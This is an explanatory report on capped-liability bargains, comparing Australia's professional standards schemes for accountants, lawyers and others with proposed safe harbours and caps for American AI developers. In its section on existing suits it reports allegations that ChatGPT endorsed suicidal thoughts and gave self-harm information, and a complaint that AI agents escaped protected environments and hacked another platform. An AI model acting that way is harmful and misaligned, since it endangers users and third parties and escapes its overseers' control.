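# Capped liability in exchange for audited safety practice: professional schemes and AI developers

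## What each side gives in a capped-liability bargain

In a capped-liability bargain, the law sets a maximum on the damages that a professional or company must pay when its work causes loss. In exchange, the professional or company takes on duties to carry insurance, follow a code of practice, deal with complaints and let outsiders check its work. Australia has used such bargains since the 1990s for accountants, lawyers, engineers and other professions. In 2025 and 2026, American legislators and policy researchers drew up related bargains for AI developers, offering several kinds of legal protection in return for certification or disclosure.

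CPA Australia, in *Professional Standards Scheme*, tells the accountants it covers to print "Liability limited by a scheme approved under Professional Standards Legislation" on their promotional material, and New South Wales' *Professional Standards Act 1994* (1994) makes it an offence to leave such a notice off. Suppose a freight company pays a chartered accountant $60,000 for tax advice and loses $10 million because the advice was careless. The Australian Capital Territory's *Civil Law (Wrongs) Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand Professional Standards Scheme* (2025), one jurisdiction's copy of a scheme that runs nationally until July 2030, caps liability at $2 million for a job with a fee below $100,000. To rely on the cap, the accountant has to satisfy the court that she holds an insurance policy that meets her association's standards and would pay at least that much. If she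 does, the company recovers at most $2 million, including any legal costs and interest the court awards, since both count as damages under the Act, and it bears the other $8 million of the loss itself.

A larger fee would have meant a higher cap. For a $150,000 job the cap would have been $5 million, and for a $350,000 job it would have been $10 million, enough to cover the whole loss. If the accountant had let her insurance policy lapse, she would lose the cap and owe the full $10 million, whether or not she could pay it. The Act also does not limit liability for fraud, dishonesty, breach of trust, death or personal injury.

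### Negligence, clients and third parties

The freight company can sue its accountant for breach of contract. It may also be able to sue in tort, which lets people recover for wrongful harm even if they had no agreement with whoever caused it. Most tort claims over accidental harm rest on negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable person or firm would take. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell short of it, that this failure caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. Physical injury and property damage qualify easily, but purely financial or emotional harm often does not.

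Damages compensate the claimant and deter carelessness in others, who want to avoid paying them. A cap weakens both effects when a loss exceeds it, so anyone who proposes one has to say what will make up for the lost deterrence.

A client can prepare for a liability cap by reading the notice on the firm's letterhead, asking for a higher limit, hiring another firm or buying its own insurance. A third party, someone harmed who had no contract with the defendant, can do none of this. Tort law still protects third parties. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that the duty of care does not come from contract, and that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. In New South Wales, a scheme can limit liability in tort as well as contract, so the cap can bind a lender who relied on an accountant's work but never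 received a letter disclosing the cap.

### What American AI developers already face

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can be sued for negligence in the United States without any new statute. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls advance regulation of these models anaemic and expects the common law of torts, which judges have built up case by case, to be the main way they are governed until that changes. Two other doctrines could make developers pay even if they had been careful. Courts apply strict liability, or liability without fault, to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, though they are slow to add to the list. Products liability, a mixture of strict and fault-based rules for defective goods, would apply if courts treat AI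 systems as products.

Most of the suits so far concern chatbots and their users. In February 2026, a San Francisco court consolidated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or gave people information about how to harm themselves (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The families were still fighting these suits in December (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026). Bernard and Hendrix counted thirteen more complaints against OpenAI over two days in October, eight of them from state attorneys general who mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

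Third parties have begun to sue too. A federal judge refused to halt a wrongful death suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself, the Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. An Australian-style cap would not cover these claims, because they are about death and injury. A cap for AI developers would have to cover more than the accountants' cap does to give them any relief from the suits they now face.

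It is hard to say how much these claims are worth. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by a mother whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida let the main claims go forward in 2025. National Law Review reads the ruling as treating the chatbot as a product for claims about its design, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The two readings differ little, because a ruling at that stage decides only whether a case may continue, and the parties settled before any decision on the merits. Developers also have untested defences under free-speech law and Section 230, the 1996 federal provision that protects online platforms from liability for what other people post.

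Accidents during development raise different problems. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a company whose researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. They thought the company might well be liable under existing law. The plaintiffs in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (November 2026) allege something similar. They say that in July hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from protected environments at OpenAI and hacked into another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. They are suing five developers for an injunction, a court order to change conduct, so a cap on damages would not affect their suit.

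### What a law can offer

Suppose an agent of this kind ruins $10 million of equipment at a hospital that has never dealt with the developer. Under ordinary negligence law, the hospital has to prove carelessness, causation and the amount of its loss to recover the $10 million. If the developer was reckless, a jury might also award punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. Legislators can improve the developer's position in six main ways, which the table ranks from strongest to weakest.

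| Reward to the developer | What the hospital must still prove | What it can recover from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | No proof helps if the claim is of the protected kind | Nothing |
| Safe harbour (full) | That the developer did not follow the specified practices, then negligence, causation and loss | Nothing if the developer followed them; otherwise $10 million |
| Liability cap of $2 million | Negligence, causation and loss | $2 million |
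| Bar on punitive damages | Negligence, causation and loss | $10 million, with no punitive award |
| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Enough to overturn the presumption, then causation and loss | $10 million if it succeeds; otherwise nothing |
| Compliance admissible as evidence | Negligence, causation and loss, against a developer that can show the jury its compliance record | $10 million if the jury still finds negligence |

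Writers on AI policy do not always distinguish the top two entries in the table. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes "immunity" that companies earn through outside audits and disclosure. This is a safe harbour because it depends on conduct. The effect of any safe harbour depends heavily on who has to prove compliance. The table assumes the burden is on the hospital, although most of the evidence will be in the developer's files. A statute could equally put the burden on the developer, just as the Australian scheme requires the accountant to prove her insurance.

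A cap's place in the ranking depends on its size and on whether it applies to each claim or to the whole incident. A $2 million cap would reduce the hospital's compensation by four-fifths, while a $20 million cap would not reduce it at all if it applied to each claim separately, as it does in New South Wales. If the $20 million cap applied to the whole incident and the agent had done the same damage at ten hospitals, they would share $20 million among losses of $100 million, and each would get only $2 million.

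Because the hospital already carries the burden of proving negligence, a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care changes little unless the statute also requires unusually strong evidence to overturn it. If it does, a claimant with weak evidence may recover nothing, and would have done better under the cap. The last row is close to current law, so a developer that receives only this in exchange for an audit gains very little. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts already accept compliance with regulations as evidence of reasonable care, but generally treat it as necessary rather than sufficient.

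### What the protected party gives in return

Insurance comes first among the duties because it is the only one that pays victims. Insurers may also charge careless firms more or refuse to cover them, though people disagree about how closely insurers supervise their customers.

The remaining duties help a victim only if they prevent the harm. A code describes careful practice. CPA Australia, for example, expects its practitioners to keep a risk-management framework and complete 120 hours of continuing training. Audits check whether members follow the code, and practitioners must take part in the association's review programme when selected. Complaint handling covers grievances too small for a lawsuit, and an association can back it with fines or suspension. Reporting rules require an accountant to tell the association promptly about any claim likely to exceed the minimum insurance, and the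 association to report every year to a government-appointed council. Disclosure informs clients through the letterhead notice and, in the AI proposals, the public through safety documents. The letterhead notice is of no use to the hospital, which had no supplier to choose. Published safety documents might help if outsiders read them and press the developer to fix the problems they find.

### Why insurance and a cap tend to come together

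Insurers only sell cover up to a stated sum, so legislators who want to make professionals insure against liability have to choose a figure. Professionals then ask not to be liable beyond it, and a cap at the same figure makes their whole liability insurable. The Australian Capital Territory's *Explanatory Statement* (2025) to the chartered accountants' scheme calls the result a trade-off and traces the national legislation to the insurance crisis of 2002.

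The Professional Standards Councils, the government bodies that approve the schemes, argue in *Consumer information* that the client gains as well, because a client who wins against an underinsured professional may collect nothing and still have court costs to pay. If the freight company's accountant had no insurance and $400,000 to her name, an uncapped judgment for $10 million would be worth about $400,000, while a capped, insured one would be worth $2 million. The argument weakens as the defendant gets richer. The hospital could collect its $10 million from a developer with billions in revenue even if the developer had no insurance, so a $2 million cap would cost the hospital $8 million. The developer's case starts to resemble the accountant's only when losses are large enough to threaten the developer's solvency.

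Insurance can be compulsory without a cap on liability. Drivers in most American states must carry a minimum amount of liability cover but remain personally liable for anything above it.

### Safety practice or paperwork

Defenders of these bargains say that a cap leads firms to adopt safety practices they would otherwise skip, makes insurers willing to cover the risks, and brings out information that firms would otherwise keep to themselves. The claim about information has the most support from people with no stake in protecting developers. Ramakrishnan, who wants courts to widen negligence liability for AI, nonetheless expects the fear of being sued to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, since a record of known dangers would be especially useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. His remedy is regulation with neutral outside experts. Defenders of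 caps would answer that limiting liability gives developers less reason to avoid creating such records.

Critics say that the bargain moves losses onto victims in return for paperwork. When the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, was preparing *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), one group that commented warned of "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits to escape liability. The agency left open whether AI companies should have safe harbours at all. Van der Merwe and colleagues object that once compliance brings protection, a company has less reason to do more than the standard requires, and that the standard may soon be out of date in a field as young as AI safety. This objection holds even if the audits are honest.

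Much of the disagreement is over what firms would do without the bargain. If an audited developer tests its models more thoroughly than it otherwise would, some hospitals avoid losses, and that benefit has to be weighed against what other hospitals cannot recover. If the audit only certifies what the developer was already doing, the hospitals give up compensation and get nothing in return. The accountants' case shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell which is happening. The Professional Standards Councils recorded in *Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand* (2025) that in February 2025 they approved the chartered accountants' cap for another five years, after weighing systemic exam cheating at KPMG Australia and the use of confidential tax plans for profit at PwC Australia. They pointed to the steps the association was taking in response. A defender can argue that the need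 to renew gave the Councils leverage over the profession, and a critic can reply that the profession kept its cap.

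## How Australia's professional standards schemes work

Australian states created these schemes when insurers were retreating from professional indemnity insurance, which pays claims against professionals for faulty work. According to the Professional Standards Councils' *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), clients risked paying more for insured professionals or hiring uninsured ones who could not compensate them. New South Wales enacted the *Professional Standards Act 1994* in December of that year and brought it into force in May 1995. The first schemes, for engineers and solicitors, followed in 1996, and Western Australia set up its own Professional Standards Council in 1997.

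Only those two states had Councils when the large insurer HIH collapsed in 2001 and professional cover became scarce and expensive across the country. Victoria created a Council in 2003, followed by Queensland, South Australia and the two territories in 2004 and Tasmania in 2005. By June 2025, 18 schemes covered about 100,100 people, nine in ten of them accountants, solicitors or barristers.

Both waves of legislation responded to a shortage of insurance, but even the first was also meant to improve professional conduct. When the New South Wales attorney-general, John Hannaford, introduced the 1994 bill, he told parliament that the Council would have a charter to promote ethical behaviour and help develop professional standards.

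### From application to a scheme in force

Only an occupational association can apply for a scheme, so a single firm cannot, however large it is. New South Wales' *Professional Standards Act 1994* defines an occupational association as an incorporated body that represents people in one occupation, or several related ones, and admits mainly those people as members. The occupation can be a trade or a profession.

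The association drafts the scheme and submits it to the Council in its home state. The application covers the insurance members will have to hold, the association's codes of conduct, its complaints and discipline system, its plans for managing risk, and past claims against members. The Council then advertises the draft in newspapers and gives the public at least 21 days to comment, or 28 in some states.

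Before deciding, the Council must consider the comments, the position of people whose claims the scheme would limit, the claims history, the risk plans, and the cost and availability of insurance. The Act sets no minimum standard for any of these, so the Council has wide discretion over how well an association must supervise its members.

An approved scheme goes to the responsible minister in each state and territory where it is to apply, who may authorise its publication in the government gazette. Parliament can still disallow it, and anyone it is likely to affect can ask the Supreme Court to declare it void for breaching the Act. The chartered accountants' latest scheme took effect on 13 July 2025, about five months after public comment closed on 5 February. The Council approved it on 28 February, and the Australian Capital Territory's attorney-general gave notice of it on 13 June.

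A scheme can last at most five years, and a minister can extend it once, by up to 12 months. Schemes don't renew automatically, so an association that wants to keep its cap must apply for a new one and have it in force before the old one ends. Surveyors Australia's scheme ran for the full six years, from July 2020 to June 2026, including an extension. The Councils announced in *Surveyors Australia – Approval of professional standards scheme* that they had approved a replacement to start the day after the old scheme ended.

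Once a scheme is in force, it covers every member in the class it names, whether or not the member asked for it. It also covers their partners and employees, and the officers of any company that is a member, except those who could have joined the association but did not. If the cap applied on the date of the faulty work, it still applies however late the client sues, even if the scheme has since expired.

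### Councils, associations and members

The Councils supervise associations, and the associations supervise their members. Legally, there are eight Councils, one for each state and territory, but ministers appoint the same 11 people to all of them so they can meet and decide as one body. The Professional Standards Authority, a unit of the New South Wales public service, does their staff work.

Some Council members come from the professions they oversee. In 2024–25, these members included two former presidents of law societies that have schemes and a former professional standards adviser at CPA Australia. They know the work well, but critics could fairly question how hard they will press their old associations. The associations also pay the Councils an annual fee for each of their members covered by a scheme, and these fees brought in about $4.6 million that year.

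The Professional Standards Councils have few dealings with individual professionals. They can demand information from an association, review its scheme and comment on its annual report. If the association neglects its duties, they can issue warnings, seek fines through the courts or consider revoking the scheme, according to the Councils' *What are schemes?*.

The fines are small. In New South Wales, the maximum for an association that refuses to hand over information is a tenth of the maximum for a member who leaves the liability notice off a letter. Revoking a scheme is a much heavier penalty, but it would remove the liability cap from every member, including the careful ones. The chartered accountants' scheme had 32,808 participants in 2024–25, so revocation is hard to carry out for anything less than a serious failure by the association itself.

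### Setting the cap

A cap cannot be lower than $500,000. The Council chooses each cap after considering the number and size of claims against the association's members and the need to protect consumers adequately. At 30 June 2025 the lowest cap in force was $750,000, for strata managers, who look after the shared parts of apartment buildings. The highest was $75 million, for large audits.

The Councils say in *Professional Standards Schemes* that they may set the cap below the highest past claim if members cannot buy insurance that would cover it, provided the Councils think consumers would still have adequate protection. Suppose the largest claim against a profession was $8 million and insurers will sell cover of only $5 million. The Councils could set the cap at $5 million, and a client who later lost $8 million would bear $3 million of the loss. Clients therefore get less protection where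 insurers are least willing to take on the risk. The method also needs a long enough claims history to show how large a bad loss in that profession can be.

A scheme can set different caps for different kinds of member or work, and the Act allows a cap that is a multiple of the fee. With a multiple of ten, a job for which a reasonable fee is $90,000 would have a cap of $900,000, unless the scheme specified a higher minimum. The accountants' scheme uses fee bands instead. Both methods tie the cap to the fee, which can be a poor guide to how much the client could lose.

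If a client wants more protection, the professional has to ask the association for a higher cap, either for all her work or for a particular case. The client and the professional cannot raise the cap by contract, because the Act overrides any such agreement.

Other rules stop claimants from multiplying the cap. People with a joint interest in a claim, such as the co-owners of a building, share one cap between them. A client who sues two partners in the same firm over the same event is also limited to one cap.

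### Claims outside the cap

The New South Wales Act excludes from the cap claims for death, personal injury, breach of trust, fraud and dishonesty, as well as some claims under the state's land-title law. The cap still covers financial loss and property damage. If a surveyor's mistake puts a wall in the wrong place, the cap can limit liability for the cost of rebuilding it, but not for injuries if the wall falls on someone. The Act does not exclude gross negligence or recklessness, so an extremely careless professional gets the same protection as one who makes a small mistake.

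The exclusions differ a little between states. Suppose a solicitor misses the deadline for suing over a client's crushed hand, and the client sues the solicitor for the lost compensation. The cap can apply in New South Wales but not in Queensland, where the *Professional Standards Act 2004* excludes a lawyer's negligence in handling a personal injury claim. South Australia excludes the same claims and also intentional torts, according to the Law Society of South Australia's *Professional Standards Scheme*.

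A state scheme does not by itself cap liability under federal law, which prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct in business. A client who received bad advice can often describe it as misleading, so clients could have avoided the caps by suing under federal law. In 2004 the federal parliament addressed this by allowing the government to list approved schemes in regulations. A listed scheme's cap also applies to misleading-conduct claims under three federal statutes on consumer protection, companies and financial services.

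The government has to list each new scheme separately. *Treasury Laws Amendment (Professional Standards Schemes No. 3) Regulations 2024* listed the New South Wales Law Society's replacement scheme (Australian Government, 2024), and the government listed the chartered accountants' scheme in June 2025 (Australian Government, 2025). By the end of that month it had listed 17 of the 18 schemes, all except the strata managers', which is also the only one that operates in a single state.

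### The duties

Members normally qualify for the cap by showing the court an adequate insurance policy, but the Act also lets a scheme accept business assets worth as much as the cap, or a mix of assets and insurance. A wealthy firm could then qualify without buying insurance, and no insurer would examine its work. In the Australian Capital Territory's copy of the accountants' scheme, the clause that grants the cap accepts only insurance.

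Policies may count the cost of defending a claim towards the sum insured, so a long court case can leave less than the capped amount for the client. The member still owes the client the difference.

**Claims monitoring.** An association collects information on claims against its members and uses it to warn them about common mistakes. Under the New South Wales Act, an association "may" set up a committee for this, which may include insurers' representatives. But the Councils treat monitoring as compulsory and require the results in every application. Associations must also give details in their yearly reports of claims worth more than half the cap, which can show whether the cap is becoming too low.

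For risk management, every applicant must give the Council a detailed list of the steps it will take to reduce mistakes and explain how it will put them into practice. The list in the *Public consultation document* from Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand (CA ANZ) consists of entry qualifications, continuing training, a disciplinary system and checks on members. Since July 2024, members have had to complete six hours of ethics training every three years. Most of these measures govern who may practise and how they keep up their skills. They do not cover how an accountant should prepare a particular piece of tax advice, which is a matter for professional standards and for the court that hears a negligence claim.

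Queensland has the clearest rules on compliance audits. The Council or the association can audit members' compliance with the risk-management plan at any time, and the association must do so if the Council asks. Whichever carries out the audit gives the other a report. The New South Wales Act has no equivalent section, so the Council there relies on its general power to monitor associations and on associations' own checks.

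CA ANZ checks members' insurance, client notices, training and quality-management systems. According to *The ACS Professional Standards Scheme*, the Australian Computer Society requires members to cooperate if it selects them for a review. Such reviews can find an expired insurance policy or missing training fairly easily, but are less likely to find bad advice that looks competent on paper.

The New South Wales Act contains a model code for complaints and discipline that a scheme may adopt, with changes if the Council approves them. Under the code, anyone can complain in writing about a member, and the association must tell the Council about every complaint. The association can investigate, try to settle the matter, hold a hearing or dismiss the complaint as frivolous. If it upholds the complaint after a hearing, it can reprimand the member, order training, impose conditions on the member's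 work or expel the member. It must give written reasons within 30 days of its decision.

The code does not let an association award compensation, so a client who wants money has to sue or settle. CA ANZ leaves disciplinary decisions to separate bodies that include people from outside the profession.

Each association reports to the Councils every year on its risk plans, insurance, complaints, claims and discipline. Its chief executive and governing body must approve the report. The Councils combine the results in their own annual report, which ministers table in parliament. That report groups much of the information by profession, so a client cannot use it to look up a particular accountant's record. ACS also removes identifying details from what its members tell it before passing the information on.

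**Notice to clients.** Professionals must include the liability notice on letters, emails, invoices, websites and other documents that promote their services, though business cards are exempt. CPA Australia asks for type of at least eight points. The notice meets the legal requirement even if a client overlooks it at the foot of an email.

### When a member breaks the rules

A chartered accountant who skips her training, ignores her association's risk plan and then gives a client careless advice can still cap her liability in the client's lawsuit. The scheme must have covered her when she gave the advice, she must not have been dishonest, and she must have the required insurance. The court does not consider whether she followed the association's code. Her association can discipline or expel her, but expulsion removes the cap only for work she does afterwards.

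The cap gives members a strong reason to stay insured but a much weaker reason to follow the other rules. A member who breaches the code loses the cap only if the association finds out and removes her, and by then the client has already suffered the loss. The schemes' effect on conduct therefore depends mainly on how actively each association checks its members and how willing it is to punish them.

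A member without the right insurance loses the liability cap, and the Law Society of South Australia warns that a member also loses it when a policy exclusion applies to the claim. The client may gain little from the loss of the cap, because no insurer will pay.

The consequences of failing to notify clients of the cap vary by state. The failure is an offence in New South Wales, Queensland and South Australia, with fines of up to $20,000 in South Australia. In Queensland, the cap also doesn't apply to a client who wasn't told about it before the mistake, though it still applies to third parties. New South Wales has no similar rule.

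In some cases where a cap might have mattered, judges did not have to settle how these conditions work. The Professional Standards Councils' *Judicial consideration* describes *Hudson Investment Group v Atanaskovic* (2014), in which the client lost the negligence claim, so the court did not need to apply the solicitors' cap. In *Symond v Gadens Lawyers* (2013), nobody pressed the limited liability argument in final submissions.

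### Accountants, lawyers, computing professionals and engineers

| | Chartered accountants (CA ANZ) | Law Society of South Australia | Australian Computer Society | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme term | 13 July 2025 to 12 July 2030 | 1 July 2022 to 30 June 2027 | 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2029 | None in force at 30 June 2025 |
| Cap on each claim | $2 million to $75 million for audits; $2 million to $20 million for other work | $1.5 million or $10 million | $2 million | None |
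| What decides the cap | Fee and type of work | Size and income of the practice | Same for every member | Not applicable |
| Highest cap available on request | $75 million | $50 million | No fixed limit | Not applicable |
| Participants, 2024–25 | 32,808 | 1,811 | 1,645 | None |

The cap on accountants' liability rises with the fee for audits, insolvency work and all other work. It reaches $20 million for jobs with fees of $500,000 or more. Only audits have higher caps, which rise to $50 million at a fee of $1 million and $75 million at $2.5 million. For insolvency work, which can last for years, the scheme normally bases the cap on the highest annual amount billed for the appointment in the previous three financial years. An accountant can leave the scheme only by showing that the required insurance would cause financial hardship, and fewer than five had done so under the previous scheme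 when CA ANZ published its consultation document.

The Law Society of South Australia sets its cap by the size of the practice. A practice with no more than 20 practitioners and no more than $10 million in annual fees has a cap of $1.5 million. A practice that exceeds either limit has a cap of $10 million. A small practice therefore has the same cap for a simple will as for a $20 million property sale, unless it asks for a higher one. Its clients in large transactions bear most of the risk of a serious mistake.

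Unlike the accountants, these lawyers can opt out. The society warns practices against having only some of their principals take part. If nine of ten principals take part, a client may be able to recover the whole loss from the tenth, who could then ask the others to contribute. An incorporated practice also needs to join in its own right, or the company stays liable for the full amount even if its lawyers' liability is capped.

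Computing professionals have had a scheme since January 2019, and a new one replaced it in January 2025. The Australian Computer Society's *Professional Standards Scheme* (2025) caps liability only for members who hold the society's Certified Professional qualification. Each year they must make a declaration and complete at least 30 hours of training, and they must report claims against them. Those who sell technology services also need insurance, through their employer, their own policy or, if their consulting income is low, a policy included with membership.

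Some certified members can apply to leave the scheme, including people who run computer systems for an organisation that does not sell technology services to others. The scheme covers individual members and the people who work with or for them, but has no category for companies. A company that employs a Certified Professional does not appear to get its own cap, and the employee's cap does not limit what the company owes if a client sues it over faulty software.

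Engineers were among the first professionals to have schemes, but they no longer have one. *Engineering standard gets the nod*, in Insurance News, reported that members of Engineers Australia needed approved insurance of at least $1 million. The association's last schemes ended in 2016, and the Professional Standards Councils now list it among those that formerly had a scheme.

A smaller body, the College of Investigative and Remedial Consulting Engineers of Australia, kept its scheme until 28 February 2018. The Councils reported in *Expiration of the CIRCEA Scheme* that it had expired naturally, and told members to remove the notice from their letterheads. Engineers who worked under these schemes keep the cap for mistakes they made while the schemes were in force, but have no cap for later ones.

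### A loss above the cap

Suppose a practice of five lawyers in South Australia drafts a contract carelessly and its client loses $4 million. The practice belongs to the Law Society's scheme and earns less than $10 million a year, so its cap is $1.5 million. Its compulsory insurance covers $2 million, including the cost of defending the claim. The practice fights the case, loses, and runs up defence costs of $750,000, the figure the society uses in its example.

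The client receives $1.5 million and bears the other $2.5 million of its loss. The damages and defence costs together come to $2.25 million, of which the insurer pays $2 million and the practice pays $250,000. Without the cap, the practice would have owed the client another $2.5 million with no insurance left to cover it, and the client would have recovered only as much of that as the practice could afford.

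If the practice had employed 21 lawyers, its cap would have been $10 million. It would have needed extra insurance to match, and the client could have recovered all $4 million. The amount a client can recover for the same mistake and loss therefore depends on the size of the practice.

Suppose the five-lawyer practice used the same faulty clause for three unrelated clients, and each lost $4 million. The cap applies to each claim separately, so the practice would owe them $4.5 million in total. But the society warns that its policy treats a series of related mistakes as one loss, so the insurer might pay no more than $2 million for all three claims and the cost of defending them. The practice would then have to find at least $2.5 million itself. If it could not, the clients would receive less than the capped amount.

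## What the record of the Australian schemes shows

Clients bear any loss above the cap, so the case for the schemes depends partly on whether they make such losses rarer. The Professional Standards Councils publish relevant annual figures and have commissioned two studies of the schemes' benefits. Scandals at two of the largest accounting firms have also tested how well the associations control their members.

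### Approvals and short terms

In 2024–25 the Professional Standards Councils approved seven schemes, all for associations that already had one, and a minister extended an eighth. Five schemes expired during the year, each with a replacement ready. The number of people covered rose by 2.3%. The Councils mention no refusal or revocation in their account of the year's decisions. According to their *News and publications*, they approved five more schemes in the first half of 2026, including the first for the Association of Australian Certifiers.

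Approval is not necessarily automatic. In 2024–25 the Councils' staff met five associations that were considering a first scheme, and an association that learns it isn't ready may never apply. The Councils can also approve a scheme for less than the usual five years, and they once offered the Institute of Public Accountants only two because of gaps in its standards. In *Benefits of Professional Standards Schemes* (Cooper, Breakey and Sampford, 2025), Andrew Best, the institute's professional standards manager, says the institute brought in outside lawyers and a risk expert, and changed how it operated after they produced a long list of further gaps. This is the clearest example in the study of a scheme changing an association's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the accountants' work improved.

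Objections from apartment owners in New South Wales led the state's Council to approve the strata managers' scheme in May 2026 for three years instead of the five requested (Professional Standards Councils, *Strata Community Association (NSW)*, 2026). The owners objected to commissions and undisclosed payments that managers receive from suppliers, which can give a manager a reason to choose the supplier that pays best. The Council accepted that the problem persisted, but argued that refusing the scheme would only leave owners without its code, complaints system and reporting duties. During the consultation, the association agreed to some further measures in response to consumer groups.

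The Council added that it had no evidence of the strata managers' cap harming consumers, which is unsurprising because the cap had hardly been tested. In the Councils' figures for building and other professions, associations reported no claims above half the cap from 2021 to 2024. The owners complained mainly about conflicts of interest, which a limit on damages for careless work does little to worsen or prevent.

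### What the Councils know about compliance

Seventeen of the 18 associations sent their latest annual reports to the Professional Standards Councils on time, and the other was four days late. The Councils raised compliance and risk issues with 13 associations and demanded extra reporting on risks in the building professions. But the Councils' own reports on the schemes don't include the number of members who failed an insurance or practice check. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many members follow the rules, even when an association has the data. The Institute of Public Accountants, for example, reviews its members' practices every three to six years and records the breaches it finds.

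The lapse that the Councils describe in most detail concerns money owed to them. An association found that it had underpaid its per-member fees, and it paid the shortfall. The Councils, which rely on associations even for a basic count of members, learned of the error because the association reported it. They waived $52,500 of the interest, or three-quarters. The remaining $17,500 matches the amount listed for CA ANZ, the largest association.

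### What complaints can and cannot show

Complaints about accountants, solicitors, barristers and the remaining professions rose in 2024, as did insurance claims and notifications (warnings to an insurer that a claim may follow). The Councils publish the direction and rough size of each change but not the number of complaints, so readers cannot use these figures to compare how often clients complain about accountants and solicitors.

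Complaints are most useful for finding repeated problems. Katherine Psomas, who manages professional conduct at CPA Australia, told Cooper and colleagues that when complaints about a subject increase, her staff may prepare a webinar or add a case study to the training for accountants in public practice. Peter Docherty of the Law Institute of Victoria said that complaints and claims often come from lateness and poor communication. An association that concentrated on technical knowledge could easily miss these causes.

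Sixteen of the 18 associations told the Councils that complaints and claims had informed their risk plans in 2024, up from 15 the year before. Eleven looked for underlying causes, though the Councils thought some of them did not understand the method well.

It is much harder to tell from complaints whether conduct is getting better or worse. Vicki Stylianou of the Institute of Public Accountants attributed a recent rise mainly to stricter regulators, and thought members might be breaking the rules no more often than before. Calla Chau of the Law Society of New South Wales suggested that a new online form had made it easier to complain about solicitors. Psomas said complaints to CPA Australia may have fallen because a government board began handling complaints about tax agents.

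Clients also have to notice that something is wrong. If an accountant overlooks a deduction, the client may overpay tax for years without knowing. Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness, since they include only failures that somebody notices and reports.

### Large claims

The Professional Standards Councils recorded 10 claims worth more than half the cap in 2022, 13 in 2023 and 26 in 2024. Of the 2024 claims, 15 were against accountants and 11 against solicitors. Large claims are still rare, at about one for every 3,850 people covered. If claims were independent, chance alone would produce a difference as large as that between 2023 and 2024 about one time in twenty. A single failure that hurt several clients could also explain part of the rise.

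These figures do not separate a claim for 60% of the cap from one for three times the cap, and they do not include what the client eventually received. They therefore cannot show how much loss clients have borne because of the caps.

The Councils' breakdown of causes is also hard to interpret. They attribute 49% of the large claims in 2024 to careless communication, advice or administration, and 17% to misappropriation or misleading conduct. For 2023, they attribute 2% to lack of skill. One claim out of 13 would be about 8%, so the percentages cannot come from simply counting claims. The Councils do not explain how they calculated them.

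Clients rarely get a higher cap. The Councils recorded 119 higher caps in 2024. Of these, 111 were for solicitors and only one was for an accountant, although about 45,000 accountants are in schemes. Accountants' caps often rise with the fee, so their clients may have less need to ask for a higher cap. But many clients may not know that they can ask. Bobbie Wan of the Law Society of New South Wales said there was too little information about how well solicitors' clients understand the scheme. This weakens the argument that clients can protect themselves by negotiating, at least until someone finds out how many of them know about the cap before they suffer a loss.

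### What the associations say they gain

In February 2026, the Councils released a study by Cooper and colleagues at Griffith University. The researchers held 11 interviews with people from five associations: two for accountants, two for solicitors and one for property valuers. They also spoke to an insurance lawyer and an insurance broker. The participants agreed that the schemes were worth their cost. They said the schemes strengthened the associations' existing standards, encouraged early settlements and made the associations examine their risks regularly.

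The study is a good guide to how associations use the schemes, but weak evidence that clients benefit. The Councils commissioned it to examine the schemes' benefits, and one of their staff led the project on their side. Twelve of the 14 interviewees worked for associations with schemes. The insurance lawyer, Andrew Sharpe, had helped set up the valuers' first scheme, and the broker worked with CPA Australia on managing risk. The researchers interviewed nobody as a client who had lost money or as a lawyer for such clients.

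The five associations had also had schemes for 12 to 29 years. An outsider would mainly want to know which of their standards came from the scheme and which they would have had anyway, but several participants found this hard to say.

Sharpe said that about 80% of professional indemnity cases settle at mediation. Courts have seldom applied the caps, but he believes that they affect these negotiations. He had represented professionals facing claims well above the cap, and those cases had all settled below it.

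Suppose, for example, that a client has lost $4 million and has a 50% chance of winning in court. Leaving legal costs aside, the claim is worth about $2 million if the defendant can pay. A cap of $1.5 million reduces that to about $750,000. The client might therefore settle out of court for well under the cap. The participants counted early settlement as a benefit, and it does save both sides legal costs. But much of what the professional and the insurer save in this example is compensation that the client would otherwise have received.

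Sharpe also said that 90% of consumers are paid in full. He gave no source, and the other 10% could still have large losses.

Sharpe and Amelia Hodge, then the head of the valuers' association, said that claims against valuers fell sharply after the association's scheme began in 2010. The association required members to take a risk-management course every three years, and some large firms asked for versions based on their own past mistakes. Such training could plausibly prevent harm, but Sharpe said that mergers between valuation firms had also contributed to the fall, and the study gives no figures that would separate the two effects.

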